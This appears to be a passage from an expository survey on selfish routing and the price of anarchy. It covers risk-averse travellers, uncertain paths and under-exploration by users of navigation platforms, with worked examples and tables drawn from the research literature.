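A price of anarchy of 4/3 applies to the worst amount of traffic. In Pigou's network with total traffic r, selfish users leave the constant path empty until r reaches 1, while the planner begins to use it at r = 1/2. The ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time is 1 up to r = 1/2, rises to 1.125 at r = 0.75 and peaks at 4/3 when r = 1. After that it is r/(r − 1/4), which falls to 1.14 at r = 2 and 1.03 at r = 10. In heavy traffic, most users take the constant path under either arrangement, so the quarter of an hour that the planner saves is a small part of the total travel time.

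Brun and Doncel (2025), in *On the Inefficiency of Atomic Splittable Routing Games over Parallel Links*, find the same pattern for a small number of large users. Unlike the atomic users above, each of these users can divide their traffic over several links, as a haulage firm can divide its lorries. There are *K* users and two kinds of parallel links. With traffic y, a cheap link costs c₁·φ(y) per unit of traffic and an expensive link costs c₂·φ(y), where c₂ > c₁. The function φ is convex, rises with traffic and equals 1 on an empty link.

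For a given total amount of traffic, the loss is greatest when all users are the same size. Each user then owns a share 1/K of the traffic on every link and considers only that share of the delay they cause. Let c stand for c₁ or c₂, and let φ′ be the rate at which φ rises. When both kinds of links are in use, the two ways of dividing traffic are as follows.

| | Quantity that is equal on all links |
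|---|---|
| Planner | c·[φ(y) + y·φ′(y)] |
| K selfish users | c·[φ(y) + y·φ′(y)/K] |

With a single user the two lines agree, because that user bears all of the delay. As *K* grows, the second approaches c·φ(y), the rule for nonatomic users. Under either rule, the expensive links stay empty until the quantity for the cheap links reaches c₂. This happens at a lower level of traffic for the planner, so over some range of traffic the planner uses the expensive links and selfish users do not.

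Brun and Doncel prove that the ratio is 1 below this range, rises throughout it, and falls above it. The ratio therefore peaks when selfish users are about to start using the expensive links. In one of their examples, five users share one cheap link with c₁ = 1 and nine expensive links with c₂ = 10, and φ(y) = e^y. The planner starts using the expensive links at a traffic of 1.42 and the selfish users at 1.97, where the ratio peaks at 1.21. At that peak, the planner would send about a quarter of the traffic over the expensive links, reducing the total cost from about 14.1 to 11.7. With φ(y) = (1 + y)⁴, the two thresholds are 0.45 and 0.66, and the peak is 1.18.

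The proof covers these two families of functions, (1 + y)^m for m ≥ 2 and exponentials, and any others that meet certain technical conditions. In numerical tests, the pattern also held for functions that fail some of these conditions. With four links, each with a different cost, the ratio had several peaks, each where selfish users began to use another link.

The mix of links also matters. For a given number of links, the worst network has one cheap link and the rest expensive. The ratio depends only on the proportion of cheap to expensive links, not on how many there are. For exponential costs and an unlimited number of expensive links, the price of anarchy with K users is at least K/(1 + ln K), or about 1.9 for five users, and it grows without limit as the number of users increases. Brun and Doncel conclude that the price of anarchy is probably too pessimistic a measure, because its worst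 cases require very specific traffic and very lopsided networks.

In *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion for nonatomic users. They prove that on any network with polynomial travel times, the ratio approaches 1 both as traffic becomes very light and as it becomes very heavy. In a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, the ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour and about 1.005 at the median traffic of 360,000. But with other travel-time functions, the ratio can stay above a fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic, as they show with a network of three parallel links. Its travel-time functions are smooth and convex, but their growth rate oscillates at every scale.

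### Total travel time and the busiest link

The bounds on total travel time do not depend on the number of paths, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's original measure, the expected load on the busiest link, gives a ratio that grows with it. Suppose *m* users each pick one of *m* identical links at random, which is an equilibrium. *The Price of Selfish Routing* (Mavronicolas and Spirakis, 2007) analyses this as a problem of throwing balls into bins. Any given link is unlikely to attract many users, but the more links there are, the more likely it is that at least one does. With 40,000 links, the busiest typically has seven or eight users, while a planner would put one on each. This effect produces the log m / log log m growth mentioned earlier. The busiest link adds little to total travel time because few users are on it. If a link's travel time equals its number of users, each user's expected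 travel time is 1 + (m − 1)/m, where the second term is the expected number of other users on the same link. This is less than 2, so the expected total is less than twice the planner's for any number of links.

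## What does uncertainty change when everyone travels only once?

When everyone travels only once, nobody can use a report from an earlier trip, so uncertainty affects only which path users choose. Users who care only about their average travel time and all know the same odds lose no more from selfish routing than they would if travel times were known. The loss can be much larger if users have private information or dislike risk.

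### Users who care only about the average

Suppose an uncertain path takes c_G(x) in good condition and c_B(x) in bad condition, and is in bad condition with probability p. A risk-neutral user, one who minimises expected travel time, treats it like a path that always takes

c(x) = (1 − p)·c_G(x) + p·c_B(x).

A planner who knows only p does the same, because the expected total on the path is x·c(x). Both therefore face the problem they would face if c(x) were a known travel time. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2011), in *A Mean-Risk Model for the Stochastic Traffic Assignment Problem*, treat this reduction as trivial, but it means that all the earlier bounds for affine and polynomial travel times still apply, because an average of affine functions is affine and an average of polynomials of degree d has degree at most d. On parallel paths with affine travel times, the price of anarchy is still 4/3,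 however many of the paths are uncertain. This holds even if one storm slows several paths at once, because correlation between paths does not change the expected time on any of them.

For example, let the congestible path in Pigou's network take x/2 hours or 3x/2 hours, with equal probability. It takes x hours on average, so everyone uses it and the ratio is 4/3 as before. If the planner could see the path's condition, the ratio would be 1.5.

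The reduction requires averaging the travel times, not the conditions that cause them. Suppose a link carrying x units of traffic has a delay of 1/(u − x), and its capacity u is 2 or 4 with equal probability. One unit of traffic then has a delay of 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3. At the average capacity of 3, the delay would be 1/2.

It also requires that all users hold the same beliefs, that they choose before learning anything more, and that the odds do not depend on their choices. The last condition is doubtful for accidents, which are more likely on busy roads, as Nikolova and Stier-Moses note. Expected travel time is then still a function of traffic, but a steeper one. If both the chance of an accident and the delay it causes are proportional to traffic, the function contains an x² term, and the bound for parallel paths rises from 4/3 to 1.63.

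Uncertainty about who will travel also fits this scheme. In the model of Cominetti and colleagues, suppose x users have chosen a path, each travels with probability q, and the path takes as many minutes as it has travellers. A user who travels expects to spend 1 + q(x − 1) minutes, or (1 − q) + qx. The random turnout therefore adds a fixed 1 − q minutes to a travel time that had no fixed part. For a continuum of users, travel times proportional to traffic cause no loss, but with this fixed amount the ratio can approach 4/3 even when q is tiny and users are numerous. It cannot exceed 4/3 on parallel paths, because the adjusted times are still affine. The larger values in that model, up to 5/2, occur only when routes overlap.

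### Private information

Users often have private information, such as where they are going or how much traffic they will send. The bound of 5/2 still holds if this information is independent across users. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves this even when the benchmark is a planner who knows everyone's information, and proves the same for the bound of 2.618 for users of different sizes.

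Users can't tell which path the best plan would give them, because that depends on what the others know. The proof gets around this by having a user invent a set of other users, drawing their private facts from the known odds, and then take the path the best plan would assign to the user in that case. In equilibrium, doing this does not shorten the user's expected travel time. When the facts are independent, users learn nothing about the others from their own information, so the invented users are statistically the same as the real ones. The smoothness inequality for known travel times then gives the same bound as before.

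Roughgarden's counterexample for correlated facts has *n* drivers and n + √n roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has drivers. With 100 drivers there are 110 roads. Ten roads, chosen at random, are open to everybody, and each driver also has one that nobody else can use. Drivers see which eleven roads are open to them, but not which one is theirs alone. If they all took their own road, they would spend a minute each, for a total of 100. Since they can't identify it, choosing at random among the eleven is an equilibrium. A driver who picks a shared road then meets nine others on average and spends an average of ten minutes, so the expected total is about 918. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the lowest possible total grows like √n.

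That planner knows far more than any driver. Roughgarden also proves a theorem that holds under any correlation, provided that each driver's path in the best plan depends only on that driver's own information. The best plan in a routing game rarely meets this condition, but the same proof works if the comparison is with the best plan that does. So if drivers have different, correlated forecasts for the same icy road and travel times are affine, their expected total travel time is at most 5/2 times what it would be under the best rule for choosing each driver's path from that driver's own forecast.

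### Users who dislike risk

Many drivers would accept a somewhat longer trip to avoid the chance of a very long one. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, model this with a formula from finance. Each user picks the path with the lowest perceived cost,

mean travel time + γ · variance of travel time,

where the risk-aversion coefficient γ is zero for a risk-neutral user and higher for a more cautious one. Variance has the unit of time squared and γ the unit of one over time, so the sum is a time. In an example by Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2018), in *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing*, a path has a mean of 1 hour and a variance of 0.25 hours squared. With γ = 2 per hour, its perceived cost is an hour and a half, and converting everything to minutes gives the same answer.

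For the ten commuters, the hill road is equally likely to take 11 or 31 minutes before traffic delays, so its variance is 100. This risk leads them to avoid a road they already used too little.

| γ (per minute) | Minutes the risk adds to the hill road's perceived cost | Drivers on the hill road | Expected total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 230 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 250 |

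To separate this loss from the effect of selfishness, Nikolova and Stier-Moses define the price of risk aversion as the largest ratio of the expected total travel time in a risk-averse equilibrium to that in a risk-neutral equilibrium on the same network. The ratio does not involve the planner's routing. They assume a continuum of users who all have the same γ. They also assume that, at the risk-averse equilibrium, the variance of the travel time on any link is at most κ times its mean. Because κ is a time, the product γκ is a pure number.

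Two paths that traffic does not slow are enough to show the loss. The uncertain path has mean travel time 1 and variance κ, and the safe path always takes 1 + γκ. Risk-neutral users all take the uncertain path, so their average travel time is 1. Risk-averse users judge each path by its mean plus γ times its variance, which is 1 + γκ for both, so they may all take the safe one. Their average travel time is then 1 + γκ times that of risk-neutral users. For example, if the uncertain path takes 0 or 2 with equal probability and γ is 1, they travel twice as long as necessary on average.

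This version depends on a tie, but Nikolova and Stier-Moses's version does not. Their safe path takes (1 + γκ)·x when it carries a share x of the users. Risk-neutral users split so that both paths take 1. When users are risk-averse, the only equilibrium has everyone on the safe path, which then takes 1 + γκ.

### Why parallel paths limit the loss to 1 + γκ

The general theorem shows that the price of risk aversion is at most 1 + γκη, where η depends on the shape of the network. For parallel paths, η is 1, and the resulting bound of 1 + γκ has a short proof.

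- Both equilibria have the same total traffic, so some path carries traffic in the risk-neutral equilibrium and no more than that in the risk-averse one. Let T be its mean travel time in the risk-neutral equilibrium, which is also the mean time on every other path in use there.
- In the risk-averse equilibrium, the mean time on this path is at most T, because it has no more traffic than before. Its perceived cost is therefore at most (1 + γκ)·T.
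- No risk-averse user accepts a higher perceived cost than that, since they could switch to this path. Their mean travel time is no more than their perceived cost, so it is also at most (1 + γκ)·T.

The number of paths doesn't matter, and the travel-time functions can have any shape as long as travel time doesn't fall as traffic rises. By contrast, the price of anarchy has no upper limit when these functions can be arbitrarily steep.

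If users perceive every path's cost as between s and r times its true mean, whether because of variance or for any other reason, the same three steps give a ratio of at most r/s. This bound covers other attitudes to risk, and also users who share a mistaken belief about how often a path is bad.

The factor η exceeds 1 if users can combine stretches of different routes. In the network of Braess's paradox, each of the two routes has one stretch that slows with traffic and one with an uncertain travel time. A connecting link lets drivers take both congestible stretches and avoid both uncertain ones. In an example by Nikolova and Stier-Moses with γκ = 0.1, risk-neutral drivers ignore the link and spend 1.1 time units each, while risk-averse drivers all use it and spend 1.3. The ratio is 1.18, above the maximum of 1.1 for parallel paths. The bound for this network is 1 + 2γκ. In larger networks,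 η can reach about half the number of junctions, and Lianeas and colleagues construct networks that attain the resulting bound whenever the number of junctions is a power of two.

Comparing risk-averse users with the best plan includes the loss from selfishness as well as the loss from risk aversion. On parallel paths with affine travel times, risk-averse users' total travel time is at most (1 + γκ) times that of the risk-neutral equilibrium, which is at most 4/3 of the best. Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses show in *Asymptotically Tight Bounds for Inefficiency in Risk-Averse Selfish Routing* that the product (1 + γκ)·4/3 is a bound for networks of any shape, and that some large networks come arbitrarily close to it.

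### When risk aversion does no harm

Risk aversion can also reduce total travel time. Suppose the congestible path in Pigou's network has a mean travel time of x and a fixed variance v, and the other path always takes an hour. Risk-averse users stop joining the congestible path when x + γv reaches 1. If γv is 1/2, their risk aversion offsets their disregard for the delay they cause, and half of them take each path, as the planner would have them do. Lianeas and colleagues point out that a variance term works like a toll. Whether it helps depends on whether selfish users would otherwise take the uncertain path too often, as here, or too rarely, like the ten commuters.

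A longer average trip may not count as a loss if users chose it for its reliability. The price of risk aversion includes only mean travel times. Lianeas and colleagues defend this by arguing that a planner considers many trips, over which good and bad luck average out, and may also want to reduce emissions, which depend on vehicles' total time on the road. But in the two-path example with a constant safe path, users lose nothing by their own standard, because they perceive the same cost on both paths.

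Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2011) had earlier added up perceived costs instead, using the standard deviation rather than the variance. They found that if variability does not depend on traffic, the price of anarchy is the same as with known travel times. On parallel paths, this is because a fixed penalty for risk becomes part of the fixed travel time b. They found no general bound for variability that changes with traffic. Their measure suits a driver with a flight to catch, because mean travel time leaves out the harm of arriving late. It is less convincing for drivers who are cautious because they overestimate the risk.

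### Cautious users in finite numbers

Angelidakis, Fotakis and Lianeas study atomic users on parallel links in *Stochastic Congestion Games with Risk-Averse Players* (2013) and find much larger losses. Each user has a confidence level δ between 1/2 and 1 and judges a link by its δ-quantile, the shortest time within which they will arrive with probability at least δ. A user with δ = 0.95 allows enough time for all but one trip in twenty, and a user with δ = 1 allows for the worst case.

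In their first model, the links are predictable, but each of *n* users travels only with some probability. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 3n when travel times are affine. If everyone chose the link that is quickest for a lone user, the trip would take at most *n* times as long as it takes the lone user. So no user perceives a higher cost than this in equilibrium, and no plan can get a traveller there faster than the lone user. The factor of 3 accounts for the difference between users' perceived costs and their actual average travel times.

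The ratio can grow in proportion to *n*. In one example, 100 users each travel with probability 1/100 and plan for the worst case. One fast link takes 1 minute per traveller using it, and each of 50 slow links takes 50 minutes per traveller. In one equilibrium, 50 users choose the fast link and the others choose a slow link each. Users of the fast link plan for all 50 of them travelling, so everyone plans for a 50-minute trip and nobody gains by switching. The expected total travel time of those who actually travel is about 25.7 minutes. If all 100 users chose the fast link, it would be 1.99 minutes. The ratio is about 13, and for general *n* it is roughly *n*/8.

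Risk-neutral users would all choose the fast link in this network, since each would expect to spend 1.99 minutes there. Users with a confidence level of 99% would too, as they would plan for at most five minutes. The loss comes from planning for all 49 other users to appear, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁸.

The risk arises because the number of users is finite. If a continuum of users decide independently whether to travel, a fixed fraction always travels, and planning for the worst case is the same as planning for the average. But when only one of 100 users is expected to travel, the actual number can be several times the mean.

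In the second model everyone travels, but each link independently has some probability of being faulty, which makes its travel time longer. This model is the closest match to a set of uncertain paths. Angelidakis and colleagues state that the price of anarchy can then be unbounded, even if all users have the same confidence level and travel times are affine. They give no example, but two paths and a single user are enough to make it unbounded. The loss can come from too much caution or too little.

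- **Too much caution.** The uncertain path takes 1 minute, or M minutes with probability 1/M, so it takes just under 2 on average. The safe path takes M − 1. A user with δ = 1 takes the safe path, and the ratio is more than (M − 1)/2.
- **Too little caution.** The uncertain path takes 30 minutes with probability 95% and M minutes otherwise, and the safe path takes 60. A user with δ = 0.95 counts on 30 minutes and takes the uncertain path, whatever M is. With M = 10,000, the average trip takes 528.5 minutes, almost nine times as long as the safe path.

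Traffic plays no role in either case, so a continuum of users would do just as badly. Nikolova and Stier-Moses obtain a finite bound because they fix γκ, which limits the ratio of perceived cost to mean travel time. If κ can grow without limit, so can their price of risk aversion. The two sets of results therefore differ more because of how far perceived costs can depart from the mean than because users are atomic.

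When drivers have different confidence levels, they may keep switching to links they prefer without ever reaching an equilibrium. Angelidakis and colleagues give an example with 57 drivers on three links. Three of the drivers, with confidence levels of 75%, 58% and 60%, can repeat a cycle of six switches forever. Each switch benefits the driver who makes it, so no potential function exists. There is still an equilibrium, as there always is on parallel links in this model if all drivers have the same probability of travelling.

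### Is variance the right measure of risk?

The most serious objection to the mean-plus-variance formula is that it can favour a path that is never faster. Suppose a safe path always takes 60 minutes, while an uncertain one takes 20 or 58 with equal probability. The uncertain path is always faster, but it has a mean of 39 minutes and a variance of 361. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the formula gives it a value of 75.1 minutes, so users choose the safe path. This happens because unusually short trips increase the variance just as unusually long ones do.

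The following table compares five measures on these two paths and on a third, which is the last example above with M = 1,000.

| Perceived cost in minutes | Always 60 | 20 or 58, equally likely | 30 with probability 95%, otherwise 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 39 | 78.5 |
| Mean + 0.1 × variance | 60 | 75.1 | 4,548 |
| Mean + 1.2 × standard deviation | 60 | 61.8 | 332 |
| 95% quantile | 60 | 58 | 30 |
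| Average of the worst 5% of trips | 60 | 58 | 1,000 |

One reply is that a slower but predictable path can be a sensible choice. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2011) give the example of an intercity bus that must not arrive early because the depot has no room for it. Lianeas and colleagues mention live audio and video, which suffer when delays vary. They add that if travel times follow a normal distribution, mean plus variance ranks paths exactly as a standard form of expected utility does. This last argument does not apply to a path that is either good or bad, because its travel times are far from normally distributed.

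Standard deviation has the advantage of being measured in units of time, like the mean. For normally distributed travel times, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is also a quantile; with a multiple of about 1.64, a driver exceeds it on one trip in twenty. A path that is never faster than another therefore cannot have a lower perceived cost, although it can with other distributions, as the third row of the table shows. The bound for parallel paths has the same form as before, with κ replaced by the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean. To give a sense of scale, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2011) cite a report on American cities that advised drivers to allow about 30% more than the average travel time in Los Angeles and 40% more in Chicago. If drivers treated this margin as part of a path's cost, the price of risk aversion on parallel roads would be at most 1.3 to 1.4.

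When a route has several links, the standard deviation of its total delay is not the sum of the links' standard deviations, because independent delays partly cancel out. This makes a single driver's best route hard to find, and there is still no bound for general networks. The main technical reason for using variances instead is that they can be summed when delays are independent. These difficulties do not arise when each path is a single link.

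Users who compare paths by a quantile never prefer a path that is always slower, but a quantile depends on only one point of the distribution. The 95% quantile of the third path is 30 minutes, no matter how bad the remaining 5% of trips are. Users who compare paths by the average of the worst 5% of trips take those trips into account, and they also never prefer a path that is always slower. This average is at least the overall mean and, since travel times are never negative, at most 20 times the mean. By the argument about r and s, a continuum of such users on parallel paths therefore spends at most 20 times as long travelling as risk-neutral users would, however variable the travel times are.

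For atomic users, whether the price of anarchy is bounded can depend on the choice of risk measure. Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma derive tight bounds for a range of attitudes to risk in *Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty* (2016). In their model, each link serves its users in random order. Angelidakis and colleagues report that the price of anarchy in this model can be unbounded when users minimise the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

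## Why do selfish users learn too little about uncertain paths?

A driver who tries an uncertain path takes on all the risk of a slow trip, while later drivers get most of the benefit from the driver's report. Selfish users therefore don't try some paths that a planner would test. When traffic affects travel times, a trip on an uncertain path also delays later users, so selfish users may take that path too often.

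### A path whose condition never changes

The earlier example with costs of 0 or 1/p isolates the effect of learning, because traffic slows neither path. The uncertain path is permanently bad with probability p, so a first trip on it costs 1 on average, the same as a trip on the safe path.

Selfish users who break ties in favor of the safe path never learn whether the other path is good. A planner has the first user try it so that everyone else can use what that user learns.

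As before, the selfish total divided by the planner's is

1/(1 − ρ(1 − p)).

With ρ = 0.99, the selfish total is 100. If p = 0.5, the planner's total is 50.5 and the ratio is about 2. If p = 0.01, the planner's total is 1.99, about half of it from the first trip, and the ratio is about 50.

The loss does not depend on the tie, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose a bad path is even slower, so the first trip takes M on average, with M greater than 1. The planner still gains from the trial as long as M is less than 1 + ρ(1 − p)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, this limit is 50.5. The planner would therefore accept a first trip that takes fifty times as long as the safe path on average, while a selfish user refuses one that takes 1% longer. The loss disappears if M is slightly below 1, because the first selfish user then tries the path unprompted.

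### A path whose condition changes

On most roads one trial is not enough, because conditions change. *Recommending Paths* studies an uncertain path that alternates between a fast and a slow state whether or not anyone uses it.

Suppose the safe path costs 1, and the uncertain path costs 0 in good condition and 3 in bad. The condition has a 10% chance of changing in each period. In the long run the path is good half the time, so its average cost is 1.5.

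After a good report, the next user expects a cost of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on the uncertain path and takes it. Selfish users keep taking it until one of them finds it in bad condition. The next user then expects a cost of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. As the report gets older, the expected cost falls towards 1.5, which is still above the cost of the safe path. Nobody takes the uncertain path again, although it is good half the time.

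With these numbers, a planner does best by sending six users along the safe path after each bad report and then the seventh along the uncertain path. The seventh user's expected cost is about 1.8, but there is a 40% chance that the uncertain path is good again. If it is, ten users in a row, on average, travel at no cost before it turns bad. The long-run average cost per user is 0.82 under this plan and 1 under selfish routing. Trying the uncertain path again immediately after every bad report would raise the average cost to 1.5, so the planner has to choose when to explore as well as how often.

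*Recommending Paths* finds that selfish users in this model explore too little and never too much. When the uncertain path has the lower expected cost, the planner takes it just as a selfish user would, since the trip also delays nobody and produces a report. The two disagree only when the uncertain path looks worse.

### The economic ancestor

Economists had already studied this problem without roads or traffic. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) considers people who arrive one after another and choose between two options. Each option has a fixed reward that nobody knows until someone tries that option.

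In one example, the first option gives a reward between −1 and 5 and the second gives one between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely. The first person takes the first option because its average reward is 2, compared with 0 for the second. If everyone can see the result, the next person tries the second option only if the first gave less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, everyone keeps taking the first option. The second option is better in 30% of cases, but people discover this in only about 9% of all cases.

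So publishing every report does not solve the problem and can even contribute to it, since a decent result on the first option stops people from trying the second. Publishing nothing is no better, because everyone then takes the option with the higher average.

### Learning and congestion together

Li and Duan add learning to the congestion model with a memory, in which one user arrives at a time. Each period has four steps.

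1. A navigation platform publishes the expected travel time on every path and the hazard belief for every uncertain path.
2. A user arrives and picks a path. (In Li and Duan's extended version, this happens only with probability λ.)
3. If the user has taken an uncertain path, they report whether they met a hazard, such as black ice, poor visibility or a jam.
4. The platform updates its beliefs and its estimates of the next travel times.

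Each period, a path's travel time is multiplied by its congestion coefficient before any new user adds Δℓ. On the safe path, this coefficient is a known constant α < 1. On an uncertain path, it is α_L < α when the path is in good condition and α_H ≥ 1 when it is in bad condition.

An uncertain path's condition follows a two-state Markov chain, so the odds for the next period depend only on the present condition. A bad path stays bad with probability q_HH, and a good one stays good with probability q_LL. The chain is hidden because users see only hazards, not the condition itself. They meet a hazard with probability p_H on a bad path and with a lower probability p_L on a good one, so a hazard is weak evidence that the path is bad and a clear trip is weak evidence that it is good.

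Waze's president and cofounder admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it, according to Kremer and colleagues. They add that Waze has to limit how often it "sacrifices" drivers like this, or it will lose them. Li and Duan's claim that Waze and Google Maps use myopic routing may therefore be too simple.

### Updating the hazard belief

Let x be the hazard belief before a trip. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a report is

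- x·p_H / [x·p_H + (1 − x)·p_L] if the user met a hazard,
- x·(1 − p_H) / [x·(1 − p_H) + (1 − x)·(1 − p_L)] if not.

Li and Duan's simulation uses p_H = 0.8 and p_L = 0.3. If x = 0.4, the chance of a hazard is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5. After a hazard, the belief rises to 0.32/0.5 = 0.64. After a clear trip, it falls to 0.08/0.5 = 0.16.

The platform uses the new belief to estimate how fast traffic is clearing. With the simulation's coefficients of 0.2 and 1.2, a belief of x gives an expected coefficient of 0.2 + x. If the current travel time is 10 and Δℓ is 2, the estimates are as follows.

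| | Hazard belief | Expected coefficient | Expected next travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports a hazard | 0.64 | 0.84 | 10.4 |
| User reports no hazard | 0.16 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Nobody takes the path | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

A trip raises the next trip's average travel time from 6 to 8, but the next user learns from it whether to expect 10.4 or 5.6.

Finally, the platform adjusts its belief for the chance that the path's condition changes before the next period. The new belief is x′·q_HH + (1 − x′)·(1 − q_LL), where x′ is the belief after the report. If conditions last from one period to the next with probability 0.9, a belief of 0.64 becomes 0.61 and a belief of 0.16 becomes 0.23. If the probability is 0.5, as in the simulation, every belief returns to 0.5 because today's condition doesn't affect tomorrow's. Without new reports, the belief moves towards (1 − q_LL)/(2 − q_LL − q_HH),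 the long-run share of time that the path is bad.

In Li and Duan's model, users report hazards but not their travel times, although a navigation app would know both. The model also simplifies how the platform estimates each travel time, multiplying the previous estimate by the expected coefficient. This is exact only if conditions in different periods are independent. Suppose an unused path with a travel time of 10 is permanently good or permanently bad, with equal probability. Two periods later its travel time is 0.4 or 14.4, an average of 7.4, but the rule uses the expected coefficient of 0.7 and gives 10 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9. When conditions persist, the platform therefore underestimates the travel time on a path that nobody has used.

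### Unlucky reports

Imperfect reports can make selfish users abandon a path they were willing to try. Ignoring congestion again, suppose a path is permanently good, but users start with a hazard belief of 0.4. They take the path as long as the belief is below 0.5. If the first user meets a hazard, which happens with probability 0.3 even on a good path, the belief rises to 0.64. Users then stop taking the path, so no later report can correct the mistake. Even if the first trip goes well, users may still abandon the path after several hazards close together. In total, selfish users permanently abandon this good path about 40% of the time.

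Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that such failures occur under a wide range of short-sighted behaviour. They study a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards, in which each person chooses once after seeing all earlier results. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), failures remain quite likely even if people begin with many samples of each option, and modest optimism does not prevent them. The loss from learning too little is therefore not due only to ties or to a lack of initial data.

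### Which path will the next user want?

With congestion, a trip on either path delays later users of that path, so the planner also has to consider where those users will go. In an example with two users and the simulation's numbers, both paths initially take 10, so the first user is indifferent. If the first user takes the safe path, it will take the second user 0.6 × 10 + 2 = 8 to travel that path, instead of 6. The second user takes whichever path looks quicker.

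| Hazard belief | Second user's expected time if the first takes the safe path | If the first takes the uncertain path but makes no report | If the first takes the uncertain path and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When the uncertain path is probably good, the second user wants to take it, so the first user should avoid it. At a belief of 0.1, the second user's delay there is 1.9, and the report offsets very little of the added delay. When the uncertain path is probably bad, the second user will take the safe path, so the first user helps by leaving the safe path free.

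The first user's report has its highest value, 0.8, when the belief is 0.2. Without the report, the second user would be undecided between the two paths, so any news is useful. When the belief is 0.5 or higher, the report is worth nothing because the second user takes the safe path whatever the first user found.

A selfish first user takes the uncertain path whenever its travel time appears to be below 10. A planner who gives both trips equal weight requires a time below 8 if the belief is 0.1, but would accept up to 12 if it is 0.8. For a given travel time, the planner is more willing to use a path that is more likely to be bad, because the belief concerns how traffic will develop after the first trip, which does not delay the first user.

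The term "under-exploration" is therefore a little misleading in this model. At a belief of 0.8, selfish users take the uncertain path too rarely, but the two time units lost come from crowding on the safe path, not from missing information. The simulation redraws conditions every period. Learning would matter more if conditions lasted, because a report about a permanent condition helps every later user.

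### The threshold

Li and Duan extend this comparison to an endless sequence of users. Let Q_0 be the lowest expected future cost after a trip on the safe path, and Q_i the same after a trip on uncertain path i. The planner takes path i instead of the safe path when

ℓ_i < ℓ_0 + ρ(Q_0 − Q_i),

where ℓ_i and ℓ_0 are the expected travel times now. The selfish rule is simply ℓ_i < ℓ_0. If a trip on the uncertain path raises future costs, selfish users take it too readily, and if it lowers them, not readily enough.

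Their theorem says that a single belief threshold separates the two errors. Below it, selfish users only over-explore, and above it they only under-explore. The threshold lies between two values:

- (α − α_L)/(α_H − α_L), the belief at which traffic is expected to clear equally fast on both paths,
- (1 − q_LL)/(2 − q_LL − q_HH), the long-run share of time that the uncertain path is bad.

Either can be larger. In the simulation, the first is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.4 and the second is 0.5. Li and Duan plot the selfish users' and the planner's limits for this case, and the curves cross at a belief of 0.45.

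The lower end of the interval is not exact. In the two-user calculation, if only crowding mattered, the safe path would be better below a belief of 0.4 and the uncertain path above it, as the third column of the table shows. At 0.4, either choice leaves one path at 6 and the other at 8, but only a trip on the uncertain path produces a report, so the planner already prefers that path. The true crossing is at 0.37, or at 0.36 with a third user and no discounting. Li and Duan's proof includes the time saved on the uncertain path next time if the user stays off it, but omits the equal delay this adds to the safe path. The same omission affects their infinite model when ρ is small, because the next user's travel time then outweighs those of all later users.

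In these small cases, selfish users still take uncertain paths too often at low beliefs and too rarely at high ones. The exact turning point is less certain, and the interval can be wide in any case. In another of Li and Duan's simulations, with α_L = 0, α = 0.99, α_H = 5 and a probability of 0.99 that conditions last, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5.

A similar result holds for queues. *When Mobile Crowdsourcing Meets Queueing Systems* (2026) considers customers who know the last reported queue length at a server whose performance varies. Selfish customers overuse the server, and so over-explore, after a report of a short queue, and may underuse it after a report of a long one. The paper notes that long queues may be rare in practice, in which case over-exploration would be more common. The same caution applies to roads, because a threshold shows whether users explore too much or too little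 at each belief, but not how often each belief occurs.

### How long selfish users stay away

Congestion can also bring selfish users back to a path they have left. With the simulation's numbers, the expected coefficient of an uncertain path is 0.7 when nobody reports on it, so its expected travel time falls by 30% per period. Suppose that time starts at 20, the safe path's starts at 10, and the hazard belief is 0.5. After four users in turn take the safe path, the estimates are 5.6 for the safe path and 4.8 for the uncertain one, so the fifth user switches without any encouragement.

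Selfish users stay away for good only if the uncertain path does not appear to recover. If α_H were 1.8 instead of 1.2, the expected coefficient would be exactly 1, so the estimate would stay at 20 forever, while steady use would keep the safe path near 5. In cases like this, the loss from learning too little becomes very large.

It also matters that users arrive one at a time. Li and Duan point out that users who arrive together tend to spread over different paths, which reduces the difference between selfish routing and the best plan. Two of the ten commuters took the hill road every morning just to avoid traffic on the ring road, and their trips would have produced a report every day.

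### Users who come back

Everyone in these models makes a single trip, so nobody can benefit from their own report. Users who return have a reason to explore, but they may wait for others to do it. Kremer and colleagues trace this problem to work by Bolton and Harris (1999) and by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in which several people experiment repeatedly and see one another's results. Information is then a public good, and people typically produce too little of it. Still, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* explains that people in such models cannot remain stuck with the wrong option as one-time users can, essentially because each could eventually find the best one alone.

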